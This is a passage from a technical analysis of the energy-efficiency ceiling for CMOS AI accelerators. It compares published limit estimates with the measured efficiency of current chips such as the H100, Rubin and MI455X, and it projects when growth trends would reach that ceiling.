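The same numbers show what would have to change for a chip to reach the midpoint estimate of 107 aJ.

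| Quantity | Today | Midpoint of the model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 64 aF | 2.9 aF | 22 times |
| Capacitance of its wire | 48 aF | 3.1 aF | 16 times |
| Square of the supply voltage | 0.21 V² | 0.06 V² | 3.5 times |
| Switches per operation | 300 | 300 | None |

The transistor's capacitance at the midpoint is 0.173 aJ divided by the square of 0.245 volts. The combined capacitance of the transistor and its wire has to fall by a factor of 19, while the lower voltage contributes only a factor of 3.5. If the voltage fell to 0.245 volts and the capacitances stayed the same, an operation would use 2.0 fJ, which would limit efficiency to 5 × 10^14 operations per joule.

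Recent trends give little reason to expect such a large reduction. The IRDS notes that stray capacitance at the edges of the gate already exceeds the capacitance over the channel, and that its share grows as transistors shrink. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi attribute the slowdown in energy savings to fundamental physical limits and growing stray effects in *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*. Neither source shows that a factor of 19 is impossible, but to reach it engineers would have to eliminate most of the stray capacitance as well as shrink the transistor.

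The midpoints are also hard to reconcile with each other. The midpoint for wire length implies transistors about five times smaller than today's. If capacitance shrinks in proportion to size, that gives about 13 aF per transistor instead of 2.9 aF. Switching would then use 0.78 aJ, and the ceiling at the midpoints would fall from 9.3 × 10^15 to 3.5 × 10^15.

The simulation cannot detect such conflicts because it draws the energy per switch independently of voltage and transistor size. A draw may combine 0.03 aJ with 0.6 volts, which implies a charge of only a third of an electron. Linking these inputs would make the transistor and wire terms rise and fall together. This would widen the error bars and raise the central value somewhat, because the terms would differ less often.

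### The ceiling with roadmap inputs

Frank and Edwards start from the industry roadmap and expect the energy of a logic node to stop falling at about 0.2 fJ. If an operation switches 30 nodes, it uses 6 fJ, and the maximum efficiency is 1.7 × 10^14 operations per joule. With 300 nodes, the maximum is 1.7 × 10^13. These values are 28 and 280 times lower than the published central value.

However, a logic node includes more than one transistor. The IRDS models it as an inverter driving a wire and three more inverters of the same size. A 4-bit multiplier with 300 transistors has about 75 gates, so 300 transistor switches correspond to roughly 75 node switches. The node energy replaces both terms of the model.

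With 75 nodes, an operation uses 15 fJ and the roadmap ceiling is 6.7 × 10^13 operations per joule. This is about 1/70 of the published value, or 2.6 standard deviations below it, and well outside the 90% interval.

The roadmap figure is too pessimistic to be a ceiling, since the 4-bit test chip already reaches 9.6 × 10^13 operations per joule, mostly by running at 0.46 volts. For 2022, Frank and Edwards give 490 aJ per node at the roadmap's voltage of about 0.7 volts. Scaling this to 0.46 volts and multiplying by 75 nodes gives 16 fJ per operation. The chip's measured 10.5 fJ lies between this figure and the 7.1 fJ calculated from single transistors.

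The next table shows the ceiling for each node energy that Frank and Edwards calculate for conventional switching at the end of the roadmap, along with the 0.2 fJ minimum.

| Energy per node | 30 nodes | 75 nodes | 300 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 aJ, roadmap voltage in 2037 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 5.6 × 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| 200 aJ, roadmap minimum | 1.7 × 10^14 | 6.7 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| 40 aJ, 0.245 volts | 8.3 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^14 | 8.3 × 10^13 |
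| 9.8 aJ, best voltage for slow operation | 3.4 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 3.4 × 10^14 |

At 0.245 volts and 75 nodes, the ceiling is 3.3 × 10^14, close to the 5 × 10^14 that Ho and colleagues' formula gives at the same voltage with today's capacitances. The two approaches give similar results when they use the same voltage and similar capacitances, so the factor of 70 between their estimates comes from different assumptions about those two quantities.

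The last row of the table comes close to the published central value if an operation needs only 30 nodes. But it requires a voltage so low that Frank and Edwards warn thermal noise could cause errors. The transistor channels reach the noise limit long before the whole node does because they hold only a small part of its energy.

Ho and colleagues' central value leaves only 2.8 aJ for each of 75 nodes, including wires. This is about 680 kT, which is ample for a reliable signal if very little of the capacitance is stray. It is unclear whether a gate that drives several others can work with so little stray capacitance.

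### What the error bars leave out

The published error bars cover uncertainty about the inputs, assuming that the model is correct. Choosing between a nearly ideal transistor and a complete logic node changes the result by more than a factor of 25, the full width of the one-standard-deviation interval. The error bars also exclude the possibility that stray capacitance stays near its present level, because the highest switching energy in the model is 1 aJ, while switching today's 64 aF at 0.245 volts would take 3.8 aJ.

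The model also excludes memory. For one large matrix multiplication with 50 megabytes of on-chip storage, DRAM alone adds about 2 fJ per operation at present energies. Adding this to the central estimate of 0.21 fJ would lower the efficiency to about 4.5 × 10^14 operations per joule, near the bottom of the 90% interval. Including memory would therefore shift the distribution down as well as widen it.

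Leakage has a similar effect at the low-voltage end. In the simulation, wires use a quarter as much energy at 0.1 volts as at 0.2 volts, but most real circuits would use more energy at 0.1 volts.

The FP16 ceiling also depends on how energy grows with precision, which is uncertain. The published conversion divides by exactly 16, but comparisons of real circuits suggest the factor could be about three times smaller. Treating this factor of three as one standard deviation, independent of the other terms, would increase the total standard deviation from 0.7 to about 0.85 orders of magnitude. The 90% interval for the FP16 ceiling would then widen from 2.1 × 10^13–4.1 × 10^15 to about 1.2 × 10^13–7 × 10^15 operations per joule.

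### Other estimates

Other authors give limits that range over more than six orders of magnitude, mostly because they count different things.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) calculates a limit from the Landauer principle alone. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it discards at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. One joule can erase at most 3 × 10^20 bits at room temperature, so the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

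At that limit, a whole 8-bit operation would use 0.033 aJ, about the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range for a single transistor switch. The calculation leaves no margin for thermal noise. Using 61 kT per bit, enough to limit an H100-sized chip to about one error a year, would lower the result to 4 × 10^17. Ordinary logic also discards information at many gates inside a multiplier, not just at its output. A circuit that erased only 10 bits per operation would need mostly reversible logic, which goes beyond conventional CMOS. For the current type of chip, Forethought uses Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 200-fold improvement.

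*Maps for Energy Efficiency in Computing* (Shankar, 2023) puts the headroom for microelectronic systems at up to 10^8. This also seems to be the distance from a thermodynamic limit, since Shankar compares all energies with that limit at 300 kelvin. The H100's 0.7 pJ per FP16 operation is similarly 2.4 × 10^8 times the Landauer limit for one bit. Shankar's figure is therefore of little use for estimating what CMOS can achieve.

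At the other extreme, Frank and Edwards put the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic at about the energy of one synapse firing in the human brain, which they estimate very roughly at 29 fJ. At the roadmap's 0.2 fJ per node switch, that is about 140 switches, which is plausible for an 8-bit operation.

| Source | Limit | Operations per joule | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 10 bit erasures per 8-bit operation | 3 × 10^19 | Landauer limit only |
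| Ho and colleagues | 0.21 fJ per FP4 operation | 4.7 × 10^15 | Transistors near the noise limit, short wires |
| Frank and Edwards | About 29 fJ per 8-bit operation | 3.5 × 10^13 | Complete logic nodes |
| Floor cited in a 2026 review | About 100 fJ per operation | 10^13 | CMOS systems, precision not stated |

The last row comes from *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026). The paper reports that the energy floor of CMOS is typically put at around 100 fJ per operation, citing *Efficient reservoir computing with memristors* (Marinella and Agarwal, 2019) and Ho and colleagues.

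The second citation does not support the claim. A lower limit of 100 fJ is about 470 times the central FP4 value of Ho and colleagues and 29 times their FP16 value. Even with every input at its least favourable value, their FP4 estimate is less than half of 100 fJ. The paper gives a similar figure, about 150 fJ, for an FP16 operation, but this is the energy used today, not a lower limit.

The 100 fJ figure makes more sense as a forecast than as a limit. *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy of a ReRAM* (2017) reports that the best CMOS chips for neural networks used around 1 pJ per 8- or 16-bit operation, and forecasts a tenfold improvement within 5 to 10 years, to 100 fJ by 2022 to 2027. It does not suggest that progress would stop there. For 4-bit arithmetic, Dally's test chip already uses about 10 fJ per operation.

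## How close today's chips are and when trends would reach the ceiling

The most efficient AI chips of 2026 do about 15 to 20 trillion FP4 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, roughly 230 to 310 times higher. If efficiency keeps growing by 40% a year, chips will reach that ceiling in the early 2040s. They will probably reach it later, if at all, because most past gains came from shorter number formats and better instructions, which can add little more.

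### Throughput and power of current chips

Manufacturers publish the peak throughput of nearly every chip but often leave out its power. NVIDIA gives no power figure for Rubin, the GPU generation after Blackwell. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that the GPU has two standard settings: 1,800 watts for the best performance per watt and 2,300 watts for the highest speed. They put Blackwell GPUs at 1,000 to 1,400 watts.

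AMD does not list the power of its MI455X either. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* puts it above 2,000 watts. A rack with 72 of these GPUs uses about 245 kilowatts, or 3,400 watts per GPU, but that figure includes the rack's other processors and networking.

The table gives dense throughput in units of 10^15 operations per second. The 16-bit column covers FP16 and BF16, which has more exponent bits and fewer mantissa bits than FP16.

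| Chip | Year | Power | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 0.99 | 1.98 | – |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (GB200) | 2024 | about 1,200 W | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 1,400 W | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | about 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026 | 750 W | 1.3 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 1,800 or 2,300 W | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |
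| AMD MI455X | 2026 | above 2,000 W | 5 | 20.1 | 40.3 |

Blackwell's power figure is the midpoint of the reported range. Ironwood's is an estimate from a Microsoft comparison table reprinted in heise online's *Microsoft Azure*. The same table lists Maia 200 at 880 watts, but Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives 750 watts. Using 880 watts would lower the chip's calculated efficiency by 15%.

Sparse rates are easy to mistake for dense ones. NVIDIA advertises 50 × 10^15 FP4 operations per second for Rubin, but the chip can approach that rate only if the data contain many zeros for it to skip. Chu and colleagues note that many engineers doubt that skipping zeros this way will work well. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* lists the MI355X at 10 × 10^15 FP8 operations per second. That looks like the sparse rate, since AMD says the MI455X is four times as fast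 at FP8, which implies a dense rate of 5 × 10^15 for the MI355X. Frank and Edwards also used a sparse rate when they compared the H100 with the human brain, so their figure for FP8 operations per joule is twice what the chip can do on dense data.

The table omits Google's newest tensor processing unit (TPU), the company's own type of AI chip, because its power is unknown. Google announced this chip, the TPU 8t, for training in April 2026, but Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still described it as "coming soon" in November. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives it 12.6 × 10^15 FP4 operations per second and up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. If the performance-per-watt figure compares FP4 on the TPU 8t with FP8 on Ironwood, the TPU 8t does about 9 × 10^12 FP4 operations per joule, half as many as Rubin.

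The new number format, FP4, could account for all of Google's gain. Ironwood has no FP4 mode, and FP4 doubles the throughput of the TPU 8t's matrix units. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* also links the doubling to FP4 and mixed-precision training.

### The remaining factor at each precision

Dividing throughput by power gives the efficiencies below, in 10^12 operations per joule. The remaining factors use ceilings of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for FP4, 1.2 × 10^15 for FP8 and 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit numbers. These ceilings follow the rule that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits.

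| Chip | 16-bit efficiency | FP8 efficiency | FP4 efficiency | 16-bit factor | FP8 factor | FP4 factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – | 207 | 415 | – |
| Blackwell | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 140 | 280 | 560 |
| MI355X | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 165 | 330 | 660 |
| Ironwood | 2.3 | 4.6 | – | 130 | 255 | – |
| Maia 200 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.5 | 175 | 175 | 350 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 170 | 155 | 310 |
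| Rubin at 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 130 | 120 | 240 |
| MI455X at 2,000 W | 2.5 | 10.1 | 20.2 | 115 | 115 | 230 |

The figures for Rubin at 1,800 watts and for the MI455X are upper bounds on efficiency, because Rubin probably runs somewhat below its peak rate at that lower setting and the MI455X uses more than 2,000 watts. If the MI455X used 3,000 watts, its FP4 factor would be 350.

The factor remaining between a chip and the ceiling depends on precision. Halving the number of bits raises the ceiling fourfold but only doubles throughput on Blackwell and the H100, so Blackwell's remaining factor is four times as large at FP4 as at 16 bits. Rubin's throughput increases 4.4 times from 16-bit to FP8 and doubles from FP8 to FP4, so its remaining factor is only about 1.8 times as large at FP4 as at 16 bits.

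These ratios partly reflect how designers divide chip area among number formats. According to Chu and colleagues, NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's tensor cores for FP8 and FP4 but not for 16-bit formats, because it expects most AI work to move to the shorter formats. Amazon's Trainium 3, by contrast, is no faster at FP4 than at FP8, according to the table that heise online reprinted.

A chip may also use less than its full power when it runs 16-bit arithmetic on a smaller set of units. Dividing its 16-bit throughput by its maximum power would then understate its 16-bit efficiency and overstate how much efficiency could still improve before reaching the ceiling.

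FP4 gives the cleanest comparison because Ho and colleagues calculated the ceiling for that format, so no conversion is needed. The 16-bit factors would be three times as large if energy grew more slowly with precision, as measurements on units with wide running totals suggest. The H100's factor of 207 is therefore a poor starting point for measuring progress. The difference between it and Rubin's 240 at FP4 comes from the change of format, not from chips moving away from the ceiling over four years.

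All of these are peak efficiencies. To reach its peak FP4 rate, Rubin must do about 1,800 operations for every byte it reads from memory, compared with 295 for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Few workloads other than training and processing long prompts come close to that many operations per byte.

At peak rates, however, the equipment around the chips adds less to energy use than one might expect. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and a total of 1.4 × 10^21 dense FP4 operations per second. The whole site would therefore perform 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule, which is 72% of the efficiency of a GPU running at 1,800 watts. The site's power comes to only 2,500 watts per GPU, including all other equipment, which suggests that the GPUs would run closer to 1,800 watts than to 2,300.

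### What a research chip can do

NVIDIA's 4-bit test chip is about five times as efficient as Rubin. Keller and co-workers measured 95.6 trillion operations per joule on a single benchmarking layer at 0.46 volts. On BERT-Base, a small language model, the chip reached 38.7 trillion at its normal 0.67 volts, with a 0.7% loss of accuracy. Its efficiency on an image-recognition network was almost the same. Merritt, in *Wide Horizons*, instead reports that the chip reached nearly 100 trillion on a large language model.

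The two results differ by a factor of 2.5, and most of that comes from voltage. If energy is proportional to V², lowering the voltage from 0.67 to 0.46 volts reduces it by a factor of 2.1. The zeros in the benchmark's matrices may explain the rest.

| | FP4 or 4-bit integer operations per joule | Energy per operation | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 1,800 W | 1.9 × 10^13 | 51 fJ | 240 |
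| Test chip, BERT-Base at 0.67 V | 3.9 × 10^13 | 26 fJ | 120 |
| Test chip, benchmark at 0.46 V | 9.6 × 10^13 | 10.5 fJ | 49 |
| Central ceiling | 4.7 × 10^15 | 0.21 fJ | 1 |

The test chip leaves out much of what a commercial chip needs, including DRAM and links to other GPUs. Its multiply-accumulate units work on integers, which need simpler circuits than FP4.

The chip is also slow at its most efficient voltage. Dally gives a clock range of 152 to 1,760 MHz. If the lowest voltage goes with the lowest clock speed, the chip does 0.31 trillion operations per second and uses just over 3 milliwatts. Matching Rubin's throughput would take about 112,000 copies, which would use 370 watts. But at 0.153 square millimetres each, they would cover 17,000 square millimetres, the area of 21 H100 dies, not counting any wires between them.

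On the BERT-Base figure of 38.7 trillion, the test chip, which uses an older process, is only about twice as efficient as Rubin. This comparison is a fairer guide to how much a product could gain from a simpler, more specialised design without giving up speed.

Some circuits that compute inside SRAM are even more efficient. One built in a 5-nanometre process has reached 254 trillion operations per joule. But it is only a building block for a processor, and computing in memory falls outside the definition of CMOS on which the ceiling is based.

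### Growth rates

The longest record of computing efficiency is Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Efficiency doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, which makes 36 doublings, or a factor of about 70 billion. From 2000 to 2022, it doubled more slowly, once every 2.7 years. The central estimate of the ceiling is 7.7 doublings above the H100, about as many as the industry achieved in that second period.

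Estimates for AI hardware range from 26% to 40% a year:

| Source | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, leading AI chips, 2024 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, whole systems | 34% | 2.4 years |
| Epoch AI, general GPUs, 2023 | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Epoch AI, GPUs for machine learning, 2023 | 26% | 3.0 years |

The two lowest rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes almost all the improvement in whole systems to more efficient chips, so its figure is a reasonable check on the others.

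Epoch AI's most recent summary, *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, says that efficiency grows by roughly 40% a year and doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures contradict each other, because a 2.7-year doubling time means growth of only 29% a year. The page also says that NVIDIA's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, which is growth of 32% a year and closer to the lower rate.

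AMD aims to make its AI racks 20 times as energy-efficient in 2030 as they were in 2024, but this target covers memory and networking as well as arithmetic.

### Whether the chips of 2026 kept to the trend

Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic rose by much less than the factor of 3.8 that growth of 40% a year would have produced.

| Precision | Comparison | Improvement | Annual growth |
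|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | H100 to Rubin, 4 years | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 5 to 12% |
| FP8 | H100 to Rubin, 4 years | 2.7 to 3.4 times | 28 to 36% |
| FP4 | Blackwell to Rubin, 2 years | 1.8 to 2.3 times | 35 to 53% |
| Shortest format available | H100 at FP8 to Rubin at FP4 | 5.4 to 6.9 times | 52 to 62% |

The lower value in each range is for Rubin at 2,300 watts, and the higher value is for Rubin at 1,800 watts. The FP4 range is wider than the table shows because Blackwell's power is uncertain.

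The slowdown at 16 bits also appears when other manufacturers' chips are included. In October 2024, Epoch AI named Meta's MTIA as the most efficient accelerator in FP16, at 2.1 × 10^12 operations per joule. The MI455X reaches at most 2.5 × 10^12, an improvement of 20% in two years, whereas growth of 40% a year would have nearly doubled efficiency.

Rubin's 16-bit efficiency understates what the underlying technology can do, because NVIDIA gave most of the extra silicon to shorter formats. The same decision makes the growth at FP8 overstate the improvement in the technology, because the H100 gave relatively more of its silicon to 16-bit units. The true improvement at constant precision since 2022 is probably between the 16-bit and FP8 figures, at around 15 to 25% a year. The FP4 record adds little because it covers only two NVIDIA generations so far.

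Higher power settings also hide part of the improvement. Chu and colleagues report that switching Rubin from its efficient setting to its fastest raises rack power by 20% but performance by much less. Several large cloud companies and AI labs already run their GPUs below maximum power to get more work out of a limited electricity supply.

### When the trend would reach the ceiling

If efficiency grows by a constant factor g each year, the time until it reaches the ceiling is

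years = ln(remaining factor) / ln(g)

For the H100's factor of 207 and growth of 40% a year, the time to reach the ceiling is 5.33 / 0.336, or about 16 years, which gives 2038. The next table repeats the calculation for other growth rates and for a starting point of Rubin at 1,800 watts, which has an FP4 factor of 240.

| Annual growth | From the H100, 16-bit | From Rubin, FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 59% (Koomey's law before 2000) | 2034 | 2038 |
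| 40% | 2038 | 2042 |
| 34% | 2040 | 2045 |
| 29% | 2043 | 2047 |
| 26% | 2045 | 2050 |

Running Rubin at 2,300 watts instead would delay its dates by about a year or less.

Starting from the newer chip puts the date four or five years later, mostly because the precision changes from 16-bit to FP4. The 40% extrapolation varies less when precision is held constant. At FP8, it gives 2040 from both the H100 and Rubin, and at FP4, it gives 2043 from Blackwell and 2042 from Rubin. The 16-bit date has moved the most, from 2038 to 2041.

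Uncertainty about the ceiling has a limited effect on when trends would reach it, because the number of years grows only with the logarithm of the remaining improvement factor. If efficiency improves 40% a year, a ceiling ten times higher takes seven more years to reach. The 90% interval for the ceiling gives dates from 2030 to 2046 when extrapolating from the H100, and from 2034 to 2050 when extrapolating from Rubin at FP4.

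The lower ceilings calculated in the previous section would arrive much sooner. These dates all start from Rubin at 1,800 watts.

| FP4 ceiling | Operations per joule | Remaining factor | Year at 40% | Year at 29% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logic nodes on the industry roadmap | 6.7 × 10^13 | 3.4 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Today's capacitances at 0.245 volts | 5 × 10^14 | 26 | 2036 | 2039 |
| Model with more realistic lower ends | 1.0 × 10^15 | 51 | 2038 | 2041 |
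| Published central value | 4.7 × 10^15 | 240 | 2042 | 2047 |
| Upper end of the 90% interval | 6.7 × 10^16 | 3,400 | 2050 | 2058 |

If the first row were a true limit, progress would have to stop within about five years. NVIDIA's test chip already exceeds it, though.

An error in the growth rate can shift the projected date far more than an error in the ceiling. Rubin's 16-bit figures support efficiency growth of at most 12% a year, and at that rate it would take 48 years to get from Rubin to the central value for the ceiling. The projection therefore depends heavily on what produced the past growth of 30 to 40% a year and whether the same sources can sustain it.

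### Where past gains came from

Dally estimates that the efficiency of NVIDIA's GPUs for running AI models improved 1,250-fold between 2012 and 2024, from the K20X to the B200. That is 81% a year, about twice the rate in Epoch AI's trend. Throughput per chip rose 5,000-fold, so power per chip rose fourfold.

His slides break the efficiency gain into several parts. The last column gives each part's share of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, using the higher values.

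| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from FP32 to FP4 | 16 to 32 | 45% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 32% |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 2.5 to 3 | 14% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 9% |

Larger dies also doubled throughput, but they do not by themselves make each operation more efficient. The four factors in the table multiply to a gain of 1,000 to 2,400, which is consistent with 1,250.

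This breakdown also explains why efficiency has grown more slowly at constant precision. A comparison of dense arithmetic in a single format excludes the gains from shorter formats and sparsity. The other two factors, complex instructions and better manufacturing, multiply to a gain of about 31 to 38 times over 12 years, or 33 to 35% a year, which is in the middle of the published trends. Better manufacturing alone contributed only about 8 to 10% a year, so most of the growth at constant precision came from complex instructions.

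Frank and Edwards found that transistors played a larger role over a longer period. They compared ASCI Red and Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputers in 1997 and 2022. Efficiency rose from 1.3 million to 52 billion operations per joule, a factor of about 41,600, or 53% a year. The energy of the smallest gate fell 200-fold over those years, which accounts for about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Better system design accounts for the rest. Transistors alone therefore improved efficiency by 24% a year.

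These figures suggest that manufacturing's contribution has been shrinking. It was 24% a year in Frank and Edwards's comparison and at most 10% in Dally's. Frank and Edwards read the industry roadmap as projecting only a twofold gain between 2022 and 2037, which is less than 5% a year. The three figures measure slightly different things, since the first is for the smallest gate and the last is for a complete logic node, but that doesn't fully explain such large differences.

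### Which gains can continue

**Shorter formats** can't bring chips closer to the FP4 ceiling, because the ceiling already assumes 4 bits. Moving from FP8 to FP4 increases operations per joule but also raises the ceiling. According to Epoch AI, common formats have little or no room left to shrink.

**Complex instructions** have also delivered most of their possible gains. For the matrix instructions that Dally lists, instruction overhead is already down to about a fifth of the total energy, so removing it completely would improve efficiency by a factor of less than 1.3, a tenth of the factor gained from past instructions.

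**Sparsity** does not make the remaining operations more efficient, and it has been hard to use. Chu and colleagues write that programmers largely ignored the rigid pattern of zeros that earlier NVIDIA chips required, because forcing half the values to zero reduced accuracy. Rubin instead detects zeros already in the data.

**More specialised designs** could still save some energy. Rubin has 336 billion transistors and can start about 15 million FP4 operations in each clock cycle, which is 23,000 transistors per operation. A bare arithmetic unit needs around 600. Much of the rest is memory and control logic that switches only occasionally, so a leaner design would reduce energy use by a much smaller factor than it reduces the transistor count. The test chip's result on BERT-Base suggests that efficiency could roughly double at normal voltage.

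Lower voltages could improve energy efficiency by another factor of two or more, but would require extra silicon to make up for slower circuits. The extra silicon becomes easier to justify if electricity is scarce and chips get cheaper to manufacture.

**Better manufacturing** can continue for at least another decade, but only at the roadmap's slow pace.

Combining the last three gives a rough idea of what engineers could achieve with known methods. The test chip's best result is five times Rubin's efficiency, and the improvements in the roadmap could double that to about 2 × 10^14 FP4 operations per joule, ten times Rubin's efficiency. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach this level by about 2033.

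That estimate is generous in some respects. The test chip benefited from sparse inputs and from having no DRAM, and Rubin's newer process already includes part of the improvement in the roadmap. Voltages below 0.46 volts, however, could add further gains. Dally also expects another tenfold improvement in hardware from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but only better data movement would narrow the gap to the dense FP4 ceiling. He expects a further factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient AI models, which would reduce the number of operations per task but not the energy per operation.

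The published central value is about 25 times higher than 2 × 10^14. Growth should therefore slow well before efficiency reaches the ceiling, unless engineers can remove most of the stray capacitance.

Memory is another reason to expect efficiency gains to slow. Rubin can read 19.2 trillion bytes per second. At the 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit that Olgun and colleagues calculated for HBM4, reading continuously at that rate would take about 950 to 1,030 watts, more than half the chip's power at its efficient setting. Large matrix multiplications need much less bandwidth. But as arithmetic becomes more efficient, memory will use a growing share of the total power, and each further improvement in arithmetic will save less energy.

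There are some reasons to expect faster progress. Efficiency has become more valuable now that the electricity supply limits how many chips a company can run, so a chipmaker that once used every improvement to increase speed may now use some to save energy. AI can also help with design. ServeTheHome reports that Google used AI models to reduce the TPU 8t's power consumption and to fit more computing cores onto its newest chips.

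Earlier estimates of limits are also a reason for some caution. Ho and colleagues cite a 2005 prediction by Frank that the technology of the time could reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. In 2022 the Frontier supercomputer achieved five times that figure, measured across the whole machine. The prediction may still have been right, because it covered only 2005 technology and transistors improved a great deal afterwards. The roadmap is similarly limited to the transistors that the industry now plans to build. A better transistor would postpone the slowdown without changing the physical ceiling.
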